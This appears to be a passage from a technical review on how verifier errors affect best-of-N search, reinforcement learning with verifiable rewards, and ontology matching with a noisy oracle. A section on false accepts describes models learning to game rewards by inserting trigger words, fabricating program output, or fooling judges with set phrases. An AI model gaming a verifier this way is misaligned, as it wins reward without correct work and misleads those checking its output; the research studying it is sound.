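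Their own algorithm, SURF, also estimates how often each user is too busy to answer, and reached 98.5% in the same test. It works because the researchers knew where the correlation came from and could build it into the model. The extra flexibility can also reduce accuracy. With 15 users who always answered but were wrong 75% of the time, SURF recovered only 58% of the labels, while the original method recovered them all. Because the simulated users confused digits in a fixed pattern, a method that learns each user's pattern could correct even users who were usually wrong.

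For panels of language models, better weighting seems to offer little. Kohli found that the Dawid–Skene method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weights came from the correct answers. Methods that model the correlation may do better, and Kohli cites one, CARE, that reduced errors by up to 25%. But on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, all nine judges were wrong, so no reweighting of their votes could have produced the right answer.

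## Searching and training against a fallible verifier

When a verifier rejects an answer, the generator can often produce another, so a false reject no longer means the problem goes unsolved. A false accept becomes more serious because it ends the search with a wrong answer. If the system also trains the generator on the verdicts, a false accept can teach it to repeat the mistake.

### The ceiling on repeated sampling

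In *generate-and-verify*, or best-of-N sampling, a generator produces *N* candidates for one problem and the system submits one that the verifier accepts, chosen at random if there are several. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

The verifier accepts any one candidate with probability *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. It rejects all *N* with probability (1 − *s*)^*N*, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. Whichever accepted candidate the system picks is correct with probability *pt*/*s*, the precision of a single pass. Multiplying the two gives the chance of submitting a correct answer:

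*S* = (*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1 and *S* approaches a ceiling of *pt*/*s*. Coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* and keeps rising towards 100%. The table uses *p* = 0.2, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1.

| Candidates *N* | Coverage | Success if *f* were 0 | Success with *f* = 0.1 | Wrong answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
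| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 63% | 54% | 24% |
| 20 | 99% | 98% | 69% | 31% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 31% |

With one or two candidates, false accepts hardly affect success. A false accept can turn a success into a failure only if the verifier also accepts a correct candidate in the same batch, and small batches seldom contain both. Iyengar proves that the loss is never more than *N*(1 − *p*)*f*. With 20 candidates, the verifier accepts both correct and incorrect candidates in most batches, and the system has to choose among them without knowing which are correct.

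Which of the verifier's two error rates matters more therefore depends on the number of candidates. With one candidate, the success rate is *pt*, so reducing false accepts would not improve it, but reducing false rejects would. With 20, eliminating false rejects raises the success rate from 69% to 71%, while halving the false-accept rate raises it to 81%.

Verifying a single candidate can lower the success rate. Iyengar reanalysed a coding agent's attempts at SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Submitting the agent's only patch unchecked solved 32.5% of the bugs. Submitting it only if a language model scored it above 0.5 solved 25.1%, so the model must have rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches. The best plan was to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient cut-off with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

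A stricter cut-off lowers both *t* and *f*. If it lowers *f* proportionally more, the ceiling on a long search rises, because the ceiling depends on the verifier only through *t*/*f*, and extra attempts make up for the rejected correct answers. The *ROC curve* plots *t* against *f* for every cut-off. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that the accuracy a search can ultimately reach depends on the part of the curve where *f* is close to zero, and that tests with small budgets cannot predict it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the curve and coverage to calculate exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

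Even a verifier that catches most wrong answers can leave a low ceiling on accuracy. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If they accepted every correct program and a fifth of the candidates were correct, about 25%, 33% and 50% of the programs they accepted would be correct.

### When some problems are much harder

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and the success rate across a collection is the average over its problems. Suppose half the problems have *p* = 0.39 and half have *p* = 0.01. The average *p* is still 0.2, but the ceilings are 85% and 8%, so the average ceiling drops from 69% to 47%.

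Making too many attempts is also risky in this mixed collection. After ten attempts, the verifier has accepted an answer to nearly all the easier problems but to only two thirds of the hard ones. Almost all the remaining problems are therefore hard, and an accepted answer to a hard problem is wrong eleven times out of twelve. Continuing to 100 attempts raises the share of problems solved by only 1.5 percentage points, while the share with a wrong submission rises by nearly 15. If wrong submissions are harmful enough, the best number of attempts can be quite small.

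Differences in difficulty between problems also reduce coverage. Iyengar reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged a 27% success rate per attempt on a sample of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

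Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second one. When Iyengar combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with another small model, Gemma-7B, the gain was 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

### Submitting the top-scored candidate

Many verifiers give each candidate a score, and the system submits the one with the highest score. This needs a different formula, because a larger search now pushes the choice towards the extreme end of the scale. Divide the scores into bands, and let *R*ᵦ be the share of candidates in band *b* or below. With random tie-breaking, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

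Σ (*R*ᵦ^*N* − *R*ᵦ₋₁^*N*) × (share of band *b* that is correct), summed over all bands

The expression in brackets is the chance that the highest score falls in band *b*. As *N* grows, this chance approaches 1 for the top band, so the ceiling is that band's precision.

Suppose that out of 1,000 typical candidates, the low band has 20 correct and 720 wrong, the high band has 170 correct and 65 wrong, and the top band has 10 correct and 15 wrong, because a few polished wrong answers received the highest scores. Success rises to 62% with 12 candidates, then falls to 43% with 100 and approaches 40% as more are added. Searching beyond 12 candidates therefore lowers this system's success, which cannot happen when it chooses at random among accepted candidates. If the top band instead had 24 correct candidates and one wrong one, success would rise toward 96%.

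Iyengar tested a combined score from several verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scored answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer chosen from those that language-model judges accepted. But on GPQA, the top-scored answer was right only about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. A verifier's average accuracy does little to predict such failures, because only the few highest scores matter in a large search.

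### Measured limits of search

Majority voting, which submits the most common final answer, shows how large the gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it can be. On the 128 MATH problems, Iyengar found that the accuracy of voting among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%. More samples make it clearer which answer is most common, but they don't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong.

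Iyengar's method, SPLIT, allocates a budget by first running a labelled pilot on half the tasks. The pilot typically uses 32 answers per task to estimate how difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs and how strongly the errors are correlated. SPLIT then uses the success formulas to compare choices of model, number of samples and amount of checking, and selects the best combination for the other half.

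Across seven problem sets, the best version of SPLIT in each test came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test. Always using the strongest model, for instance, lost about 12 points on MATH because the smallest budgets didn't cover even one of its answers. Treating errors as independent made SPLIT's losses 1.2 to 4.8 times as large.

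The method is better at ranking plans than at forecasting their success. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, but the plan it chose fell only 0.54 points short of the best one, because most of the error affected all plans alike. These experiments used a simulated verifier that followed the formula's assumptions. With real tests on CodeContests, a collection of programming problems, SPLIT beat the strongest-model rule by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

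The best-known earlier result concerns unit tests. In *The limits of inference scaling through resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed that false accepts limit what repeated sampling can achieve. According to Iyengar, they also found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on one attempt and its false-accept rate.

Iyengar repeated that analysis on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using its original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the truth. The false-accept rate rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and 17 models ranked in almost the same order by this rate as by accuracy (a correlation of 0.97). Results were similar for ten models on a second set, MBPP. Both analyses reused programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so the CodeContests programs, which showed the same ordering, are the more independent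 check.

If *f* rises with *p*, a better generator may not raise the ceiling. Suppose the tests accept all correct programs. A model that is right 30% of the time with a 1.5% false-accept rate has a ceiling of 97%, and so does one that is right 90% of the time with a 31% rate. The stronger model reaches it in far fewer attempts, but its mistakes are harder for the tests to catch.

Recalibration can remove the problem for verifiers that give scores, but not for pass-or-fail test suites, which have no cut-off to adjust. With 16 of 19 scoring models, a larger Llama model's wrong answers passed a fixed cut-off more often than a smaller one's. When Iyengar adjusted the cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19.

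### Which pairs of models gain from verification

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus the solver's accuracy. If all problems were equally hard, this would be the improvement from an unlimited search. In the example with *p* = 0.2, the gain is 49 points. Their resampling procedure, which keeps the last answer if the verifier rejects every attempt, would achieve 22 of those points after three attempts and 46 after ten. In their experiment with 144 solver-verifier pairs, the predicted gains also matched the measured ones more closely after ten attempts than after three.

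Verifier gain can greatly overestimate the benefit of resampling when difficulty varies, because it pools verdicts from all problems, and easy problems supply most of the accepted answers. In the collection with *p* = 0.39 and *p* = 0.01, verifier gain is still 49 points, but unlimited resampling would gain only 27. The metric is safer for comparing pairs on the same problems than for forecasting accuracy.

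Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine collections of problems. They found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger gains when the verifier was another model from the same family, and the largest when it came from a different family. More accurate solvers did not gain more from checking themselves. Among the 108 cross-family pairs in one experiment, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when the two models' solutions were more alike.

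Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models have little to gain from self-verification because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Counting such phrases does not show that the checks work, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

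Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to solve, while checking an obscure fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

### Rewarding a model for accepted answers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains the generator on the verifier's verdicts. The generator writes a group of answers to a problem, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the generator learns nothing from that group.

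With random errors, a correct answer earns *t* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so the useful signal is *t* − *f*. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of correct answers to a problem changes during training. In its simplest form, with *η* as the learning rate, their equation is

rate of change of *p* = *η* × (*t* − *f*)/√(*s*(1 − *s*)) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

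If *t* is greater than *f*, *p* rises towards 1 however noisy the verifier is. If *t* is smaller, *p* falls towards 0, and if they are equal, training pushes *p* in neither direction. Under the equation, *p* also stays at zero if it starts there, so training can only strengthen correct answers that the model already sometimes gives. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python programming with simulated noise and found that the direction changed at *t* = *f*, as predicted.

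They summarise the theory by saying that noise affects the "rate" of learning and not its "fate", and that halving *t* − *f* roughly doubles the training needed. Their equations imply a greater delay near the end. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, so cutting it to a hundredth takes ten times as long. With any random false rejects, it falls only in inverse proportion to time, so the same improvement takes a hundred times as long. Real training runs stop well before that, so a slower rate can mean a worse final model.

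### How much random noise training tolerates

Some experiments found that models can tolerate many wrong rewards. In one that Gupta and Joshi report, Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a *t* − *f* of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without noise. With half the questions reversed, *t* equals *f*, and the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

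The arrangement of the errors also matters. In another experiment from the same review, Plesner and colleagues reversed every reward in up to 15% of groups, and the score stayed within 2 points of the noise-free result. Reversing 10% of individual answers lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though it leaves a larger *t* − *f*. Reversing whole groups may do less harm because it leaves most comparisons intact, whereas independent errors at a rate of 10% would put at least one wrong reward in 57% of groups of eight answers.

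El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses from random errors, between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time and penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues found that noisy training reaches the same endpoint as noise-free training, but Gupta and Joshi point out that this does not hold with such a penalty, so the two findings needn't conflict. El Mansouri and colleagues also left out *clipping*, a common limit on the size of each update. In a short test, restoring it recovered about 6 points.

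Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. The average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. This noise doesn't average out because it rewards mistakes the model already tends to make. The researchers also found that 16% of the answers they had first taken to be wrong were correct, so an experiment that claims to train only on wrong answers may include many correct ones.

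Some of the evidence that training tolerates verifier errors may instead reflect the model or the test. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with completely random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21 points, compared with 29 for accurate rewards, although a verifier with *t* = *f* should provide no useful training signal. The gains did not carry over to other model families. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could reconstruct 55% of MATH-500 from the first part of each problem, compared with 4% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to clipping or to the model's existing strengths, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

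### False accepts that a model learns to produce

Assuming a constant *f* is reasonable for random errors but not for systematic ones, because training changes which answers the verifier receives. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* demonstrated this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers started with a verifier that had the correct answers and added one error pattern at a time. One version accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any that contained "python".

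With an accurate checker, the model ended with 86% of its answers correct. With the "Certainly" error, it levelled off at 64%, and with the "python" error, it fell to 0.6%. To earn the "Certainly" reward, the model opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly worked through the sum properly. To earn the "python" reward, it wrote a short Python program and made up the output, giving −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

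The first pattern causes a plateau because, once every answer contains the trigger, all answers get the same reward and the group has no above-average answers to reinforce. The second does damage because the behaviour that earns the reward replaces the correct method. In both cases *f* rises towards 1 during training, so *t* − *f* falls towards 0 even if it started close to 1.

A verifier that makes more errors can do less harm to training. In one study, errors on only one side of the correct answer led to collapse, while the two-sided version, which made strictly more errors, caused only a plateau. The drop in accuracy depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger brought, rather than on the overall error rate. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

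Models also find such weaknesses in ordinary verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that phrases introducing reasoning could fool, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Huang and colleagues found that empty characters or garbled text could fool verifiers that write out their judgments. They also found that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not reliably predict how well it would work in training.

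Some false accepts stay harmless. C. Zhang, also cited in the review, trained a model on programming tasks with incomplete tests. The gaps in the tests raised rewards by 8 points, but accuracy on new tasks hardly changed. False accepts did not become more common over 800 training steps, apparently because the model never learned to produce them reliably.

### Whether false accepts or false rejects cost more

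Rad and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of random error by keeping *t* − *f* at 0.3 and varying the balance between false rejects and false accepts. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8% without noise. The difference between the two noisy conditions is small and comes from one programming experiment.

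The training equation suggests that whether false accepts or false rejects slow training more depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a strict verifier has *t* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.1, and a lenient one has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6. When 10% of the model's answers are correct, it learns about 1.4 times as fast with the strict verifier. When 90% are correct, the lenient verifier has the same advantage. The model in the experiment was usually wrong, so in theory false accepts should slow its training more.

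When errors are systematic, the evidence that false accepts do more harm than false rejects is much stronger. In the arithmetic experiment, rejecting correct answers in a common format only delayed learning, because the model dropped the format and then received accurate rewards. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the model began to answer in Chinese. Some false rejects are harder to avoid, and Gupta and Joshi report that learning plateaued when they covered a whole domain. Xu and colleagues raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5 in one experiment by repairing the false rejects of a real rule-based checker.

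Plesner and colleagues advise choosing a verifier for its precision, while Rad and colleagues advise choosing the one with the largest *t* − *f*. The second rule follows from the theory of random errors. If a model can learn to trigger a verifier's false accepts, a high *t* − *f* measured before training offers little protection. High precision also offers little protection if the trigger was rare when precision was measured.

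### Correcting the reward

If *t* and *f* are known, a simple formula can remove the average effect of random errors. With *r* = 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the corrected reward is

(*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

This applies the correction for an observed acceptance rate to a single verdict. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 1, and wrong answers an average of 0. With 10% errors, the reward is 1.125 for an acceptance and −0.125 for a rejection. With 45% errors, these become 5.5 and −4.5, so rewards vary much more from one verdict to the next. The correction also has to come after GRPO compares rewards within the group, because that step would otherwise cancel it.

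Cai, Wang and colleagues developed this *backward* correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), along with a *forward* correction that needs only the false-reject rate. They estimate that rate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points with a similar method.

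*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* argues that such a correction in effect only changes the learning rate. That fits the theory for random errors, where learning faster is enough to make up for the noise. It also suggests why the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were the model's own mistakes. Learning faster doesn't help when the reward favours the wrong answer. No study in Gupta and Joshi's review had tested either correction against false accepts that a model can learn to trigger.

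Improving the verifier also gives modest gains. Xu and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and accepted those the model approved. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The recheck can add false accepts but cannot remove any, and they did not report how many it added.

Defences against learned false accepts have to target the particular weakness. T.-L. Li, Wu and Liu retrained judges on the phrases that had fooled them, which prevented all eight of the collapses seen in two sets of runs. A new search still found phrases that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers. In the arithmetic experiment, using an accurate checker on every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the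 trigger.

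## Decisions inferred from earlier verdicts

When a system trains on verdicts, a wrong verdict can affect answers the verifier never checked. Many pipelines produce the same effect with simple rules that use the verdict on one candidate to decide what to do with others.

### How a system reuses a verdict

Under a *one-to-one constraint*, when the oracle accepts a pair, the system drops every other pair that contains either entry. Suppose the mouse entry M1 matches the human entry H1, and M2 matches H2. If the oracle wrongly accepts M1 with H2, that single error adds one wrong pair to the output and removes both correct ones.

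The same constraint can also undo false accepts. Li and colleagues report 2015 results for ServOMBI, a matcher that asks the oracle about every candidate and then uses a stable marriage algorithm to choose partners. At an error rate of 30%, the oracle accepted about 44 wrong pairs, but only about nine of them reached the output. Presumably the algorithm often rejects a wrong pair because it chooses a correct pair that includes the same entry.

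*Conflict repair* uses the logical statements in the ontologies. Suppose one ontology lists "gland" under organs and states that no organ is a tissue, while the other lists "gland" under tissues. Matching the two gland entries and also the two tissue entries would make a gland both an organ and a tissue, so the system has to remove one match. If the oracle has wrongly accepted the gland pair, the system may remove the correct tissue match instead. LogMap, the matcher in the anatomy task, has rules of both kinds, so after a verdict it can automatically decide on pairs that share an entry with the judged pair or conflict with it.

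*Transitivity* matters most in *entity resolution*, the task of finding all the records in a database that refer to the same person or thing. If record A matches record B, and B matches C, then A must match C, so the system can infer this without querying the oracle.

*Feedback propagation* extends a verdict to candidates that resemble the judged one. JarvisOM, another matcher from 2015, sent the oracle seven or eight questions about the anatomy vocabularies and used the answers to train classifiers, which it applied to the remaining candidates. With a perfect oracle, its F-measure rose from 0.17 to 0.76. At an error rate of 10%, the oracle gave an average of 0.6 wrong verdicts per run, and the F-measure was 7 points lower than with a perfect oracle. At 30%, the average was 1.7 wrong verdicts, and the F-measure was 26 points lower.

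Each wrong verdict therefore lowered JarvisOM's score by roughly 12 to 15 points. The organisers ran it only three times at each error rate, so these averages depend on a few mistakes. Even at 30% errors, its F-measure was 0.49, far above its score without an oracle. On a set of much smaller ontologies, the same number of questions covered about half of the pairs, so JarvisOM had much less to infer and the errors did not spread.

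### One false accept, 100 wrong pairs

Suppose a database has ten records for one customer and ten for another, and the system has grouped them correctly. Each group contains 45 matching pairs, for a total of 90. The oracle then wrongly accepts one pair with a record from each group. By transitivity, the system infers that every record in the first group matches every record in the second, which creates 10 × 10 = 100 wrong pairs. Recall is still 100%, but precision drops from 100% to 90/190, or 47%.

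The damage grows with the product of the group sizes, so the same mistake between two groups of 100 creates 10,000 wrong pairs. A false reject can do as much harm. If all twenty records belong to one customer and the system treats one rejection as proof that the two groups belong to different customers, it loses 100 of the 190 correct pairs.

If one acceptance is enough to merge two groups, asking more questions makes a wrong merger more likely. If 100 pairs link two groups that should stay separate, an oracle that accepts 1% of wrong pairs has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of them. A safer system asks about several of these pairs and merges the groups only if the oracle accepts most of them. With a false-accept rate of 10%, the chance of at least one acceptance in nine questions is 61%, but the chance of five or more is about 0.09%.

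This majority rule works even with a fixed-answer oracle, because the nine questions are about different pairs. However, it requires the oracle's errors on those pairs to be independent.

### Grouping records with an oracle that repeats its answers

Mazumdar and Saha (2017), in *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, worked out how many questions such a system needs to sort *n* records into *k* groups when it does not know *k*. It can ask whether two records belong to the same group. Each answer is wrong with probability *e*, which is below one half, and repeating a question gives the same answer.

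The ban on repeats has a practical basis. If a project puts each question to several workers and takes the majority answer, *e* can stand for the error rate of that majority, and counting more answers won't change it. In Mazumdar and Saha's experiments with answers from paid online workers, majority voting sometimes increased the errors. *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (2018) adds that non-expert workers often get their answers from the same source, such as the first result of a web search.

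With a perfect oracle, the system can place each record by comparing it with one member of each group, which takes at most about *nk* questions. When the oracle makes mistakes, Mazumdar and Saha prove that any method needs a number of questions on the order of

*nk* / (1 − 2*e*)²

The proof considers a single record when all the others are already in their groups. If the system asks too few questions about that record, there will be many groups it has hardly compared the record with. The answers would look much the same whichever of those groups the record belonged to, so the system puts the record in the wrong group at least a quarter of the time.

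Mazumdar and Saha also give a method that comes within a factor of log *n* of this minimum, and a faster one that needs more questions, on the order of *nk*² log *n* / (1 − 2*e*)⁴. These formulas leave out constant factors, so a project cannot use them to calculate how many questions to pay for, but they do show how the number grows with the error rate. Raising the error rate from 10% to 30% multiplies the number of questions by 4 under the first formula and by 16 under the second.

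No number of questions can reliably place records in very small groups. Suppose record 2 belongs with either record 1 or record 3, with equal probability. The only useful questions are whether 2 matches 1 and whether 2 matches 3. With a 10% error rate, both answers are wrong 1% of the time, and the system chooses the wrong record. Exactly one answer is wrong 18% of the time, and the system has to guess, which is wrong half the time. The total chance of failure is 1% + 9% = 10%, no better than asking one question. Larger groups avoid this problem because the system can ask about more members.

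Later papers kept the model but changed the goal. *Semisupervised Clustering by Queries and Locally Encodable Source Coding* (2019) allows the system to misplace a small share of the records, and the number of questions then grows only in proportion to *n*. *Learning to Cluster via Same-Cluster Queries* (2021) gives an algorithm that finds every group and its approximate centre with a probability of at least 60%, without trying to minimise the number of questions. *Optimal Clustering with Noisy Queries via Multi-Armed Bandit* (2022) returns to recovering the groups exactly with as few questions as possible.

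The weakest assumption in this theory is that errors on different pairs are independent. *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* calls a similar assumption unrealistic and uses it only to keep the analysis manageable. If two customers share a name and an address, all 100 pairs between their records are prone to the same mistake, and a majority of nine answers may be no more accurate than one.

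### The Interactive Track and its oracle

OAEI's Interactive Track, in ontology matching, has run the longest series of experiments on how a reviewer's errors affect a system that reuses verdicts. Its two main tasks are Anatomy, which uses the mouse and human vocabularies, and Conference. The Conference task has 21 separate matching problems, made from seven small ontologies about organising conferences.

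A matcher can query the oracle about any pair while running, and the matcher decides when to stop. The oracle errs at random, at a rate of 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%.

The oracle always gives the same answer about a given pair, so a matcher can't cancel out errors by asking again. ServOMBI sent 2,136 requests for 1,128 pairs and gained nothing from the repeats.

Since 2016, matchers have been able to submit up to three competing pairs as one request, as if a person were choosing among them on one screen. Li and colleagues point out that real users might make fewer mistakes when they can see the alternatives together, but the simulated user does not.

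From 2016 on, the organisers averaged ten runs at each error rate, up from three in 2015.

### Scoring against the oracle's mistakes

The organisers test for error propagation by scoring each output twice, first against the true reference and then against a copy altered to match the oracle's wrong verdicts. The copy includes the pairs the oracle wrongly accepted and omits those it wrongly rejected.

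Suppose the reference has 100 pairs and a matcher finds all of them, but the oracle wrongly accepts ten others. A matcher that follows the verdicts outputs 110 pairs. Its precision against the true reference is 91%, but its output is identical to the altered copy. If the matcher has a one-to-one rule and drops two correct pairs for every false accept, it outputs 90 pairs. All of them are in the altered copy, but the output lacks the copy's other 20 pairs, so recall against the copy falls to 82% and the F-measure to 0.90.

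The organisers call the impact of errors *linear* if the score against the altered reference stays constant as the error rate rises. They call it *supralinear* if the score falls, because the matcher has then made wrong decisions beyond the oracle's own. The table shows the F-measures that Li and colleagues report for three matchers on the Anatomy task in 2018. With a perfect oracle, the altered reference is the same as the true one.

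| Matcher | No oracle | Perfect oracle | 30% errors, true reference | 30% errors, altered reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML | 0.941 | 0.956 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| LogMap | 0.877 | 0.909 | 0.872 | 0.812 |
| ALIN | 0.756 | 0.902 | 0.770 | 0.912 |

By this test, errors had a linear impact on AML and ALIN but a supralinear one on LogMap. Yet ALIN lost 13.2 points against the true reference, compared with 3.7 for LogMap and 2.7 for AML. The next table compares the oracle's mistakes at a 30% error rate with the changes in each system's output, calculated from the reported precision, recall and output size.

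| Matcher | Wrong pairs the oracle accepted | Extra wrong pairs in the output | Correct pairs the oracle rejected | Correct pairs lost from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML | 71 | 70 | 17 | 15 |
| LogMap | 263 | 67 | 86 | 42 |
| ALIN | 308 | 308 | 97 | 105 |

For AML, each wrong verdict led to about one wrong decision, and ALIN followed almost the same pattern. LogMap's output gained far fewer mistakes than the oracle made, which is unexpected because LogMap's errors are supposed to multiply.

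### What happened inside LogMap

This is probably because LogMap, according to OAEI (2023), asks three questions about every candidate pair: whether the two entries mean the same thing, whether the first is broader, and whether it is narrower. Its 1,164 questions in 2018 therefore covered only 388 pairs, of which 287 were correct and 101 were wrong.

The figures fit a rule in which LogMap keeps a pair if the oracle accepts any of the three statements. Under this rule, at a 30% error rate, LogMap would lose a correct pair only if the oracle wrongly rejected "same" and rightly rejected "broader" and "narrower". The chance of this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 14.7%, or 42 of the 287 correct pairs, which matches the table. LogMap would keep a wrong pair unless the oracle rightly rejected all three statements. The chance of keeping one is therefore 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%, or 66 of the 101 wrong pairs, compared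 with 67 in the table.

This rule is inferred from the published counts, but it also reproduces LogMap's precision and recall to within 0.002 at error rates of 10% and 20%. It is a form of the rule that accepts a candidate if any one of three checks accepts it, which rejects fewer correct candidates but accepts more incorrect ones.

It would also explain why the score against the altered reference falls. If the oracle rejects "same" but accepts "broader", LogMap still lists the two entries as equivalent, which contradicts the oracle. The altered reference also gains over 200 false "broader" and "narrower" statements that LogMap does not list, which lowers LogMap's recall.

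Li and colleagues interpret a supralinear impact as a sign that the matcher uses feedback on one candidate to decide several others. LogMap may do some of this, but the figures can be explained without it. Errors seem to spread mainly from one question to another about the same pair, so the damage stays small.

The same rule may also explain why LogMap asked 590 questions with a perfect oracle in 2015 but 663 at a 30% error rate, an increase that Li and colleagues attribute to conflict repair. If LogMap asked the three questions in order and stopped at the first yes, a wrong no to "same" would lead to further questions, and the expected total at a 30% error rate would be about 655.

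### Where the test can mislead

Errors can propagate even when the score stays constant or rises. After the oracle accepts a pair, ALIN queries it about related ones, so a false reject can keep ALIN from reaching some correct pairs. ALIN queried 326 correct pairs with a perfect oracle and 318 at a 30% error rate. The oracle wrongly rejected 97 correct pairs, and the eight that ALIN never queried bring the total loss to 105. ALIN's score against the altered reference still rose, because that reference had gained 308 wrong pairs and ALIN listed nearly all of them.

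A score can also fall without any inference. Most of ServOMBI's queries were about correct pairs, so at a 30% error rate the oracle removed far more pairs from the altered reference than it added. The correct pairs that ServOMBI had never found stayed in that reference and made up a larger share of it, which is the main reason ServOMBI's recall against it fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

Precision against the altered reference is a better measure in these cases, because a matcher that follows every verdict cannot lose precision by listing pairs the oracle accepted. In the Anatomy results, this precision stayed constant for AML, ALIN and ServOMBI, but fell from 0.98 to 0.92 for LogMap and from 0.87 to 0.51 for JarvisOM. However, precision does not show which correct pairs the matcher dropped because of an earlier mistake.

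### Why ALIN lost more than LogMap in 2023

Only ALIN and LogMap took part in 2023. ALIN's F-measure on the Anatomy task was 12.6 points lower with a 30% oracle error rate than with a perfect oracle, and LogMap's was 3.9 points lower. OAEI again classed the impact of errors as linear for ALIN and supralinear for LogMap. On the Conference task, ALIN lost nearly 29 points, while LogMap lost at most 2 points with each increase in the error rate.

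A matcher's total loss depends on how many wrong verdicts it receives and what it does with each one. ALIN asks about nearly five wrong pairs for every correct one and adds each accepted pair to its output. In 2018, for which the full counts are available, it asked about 1,123 wrong pairs, so at a 30% error rate the oracle was bound to accept hundreds of them. LogMap asked about only 101 wrong pairs. Even if the oracle had accepted all of them, LogMap would have added a third as many wrong pairs as ALIN did.

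The 2023 results show the same contrast. ALIN's precision fell by 19.5 points and its recall by 5.6. LogMap's fell by 5.2 and 2.7, close to the 5.0 and 2.8 expected under the any-yes rule. ALIN also had a larger gain to lose, because a perfect oracle had raised its F-measure from 0.835 to 0.952. At a 30% error rate, both matchers scored slightly lower than they did without an oracle.

JarvisOM had the opposite combination of fewer than two wrong verdicts per run and a loss twice as large as ALIN's in 2023. So knowing that a matcher's errors spread is not enough to predict whether its loss will be larger than that of a matcher whose errors don't spread.

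### Checking the oracle's precision

The 2023 figures also allow a check of the formula for precision after a single verdict. When an oracle with a 30% error rate accepts a pair, the odds that the pair is correct rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. OAEI reports a ratio of correct to wrong pairs of 0.21 in ALIN's questions and 0.327 in LogMap's. Acceptance raises these odds to 0.49 and 0.76, so 33% of the pairs accepted for ALIN and 43% of those accepted for LogMap should be correct.

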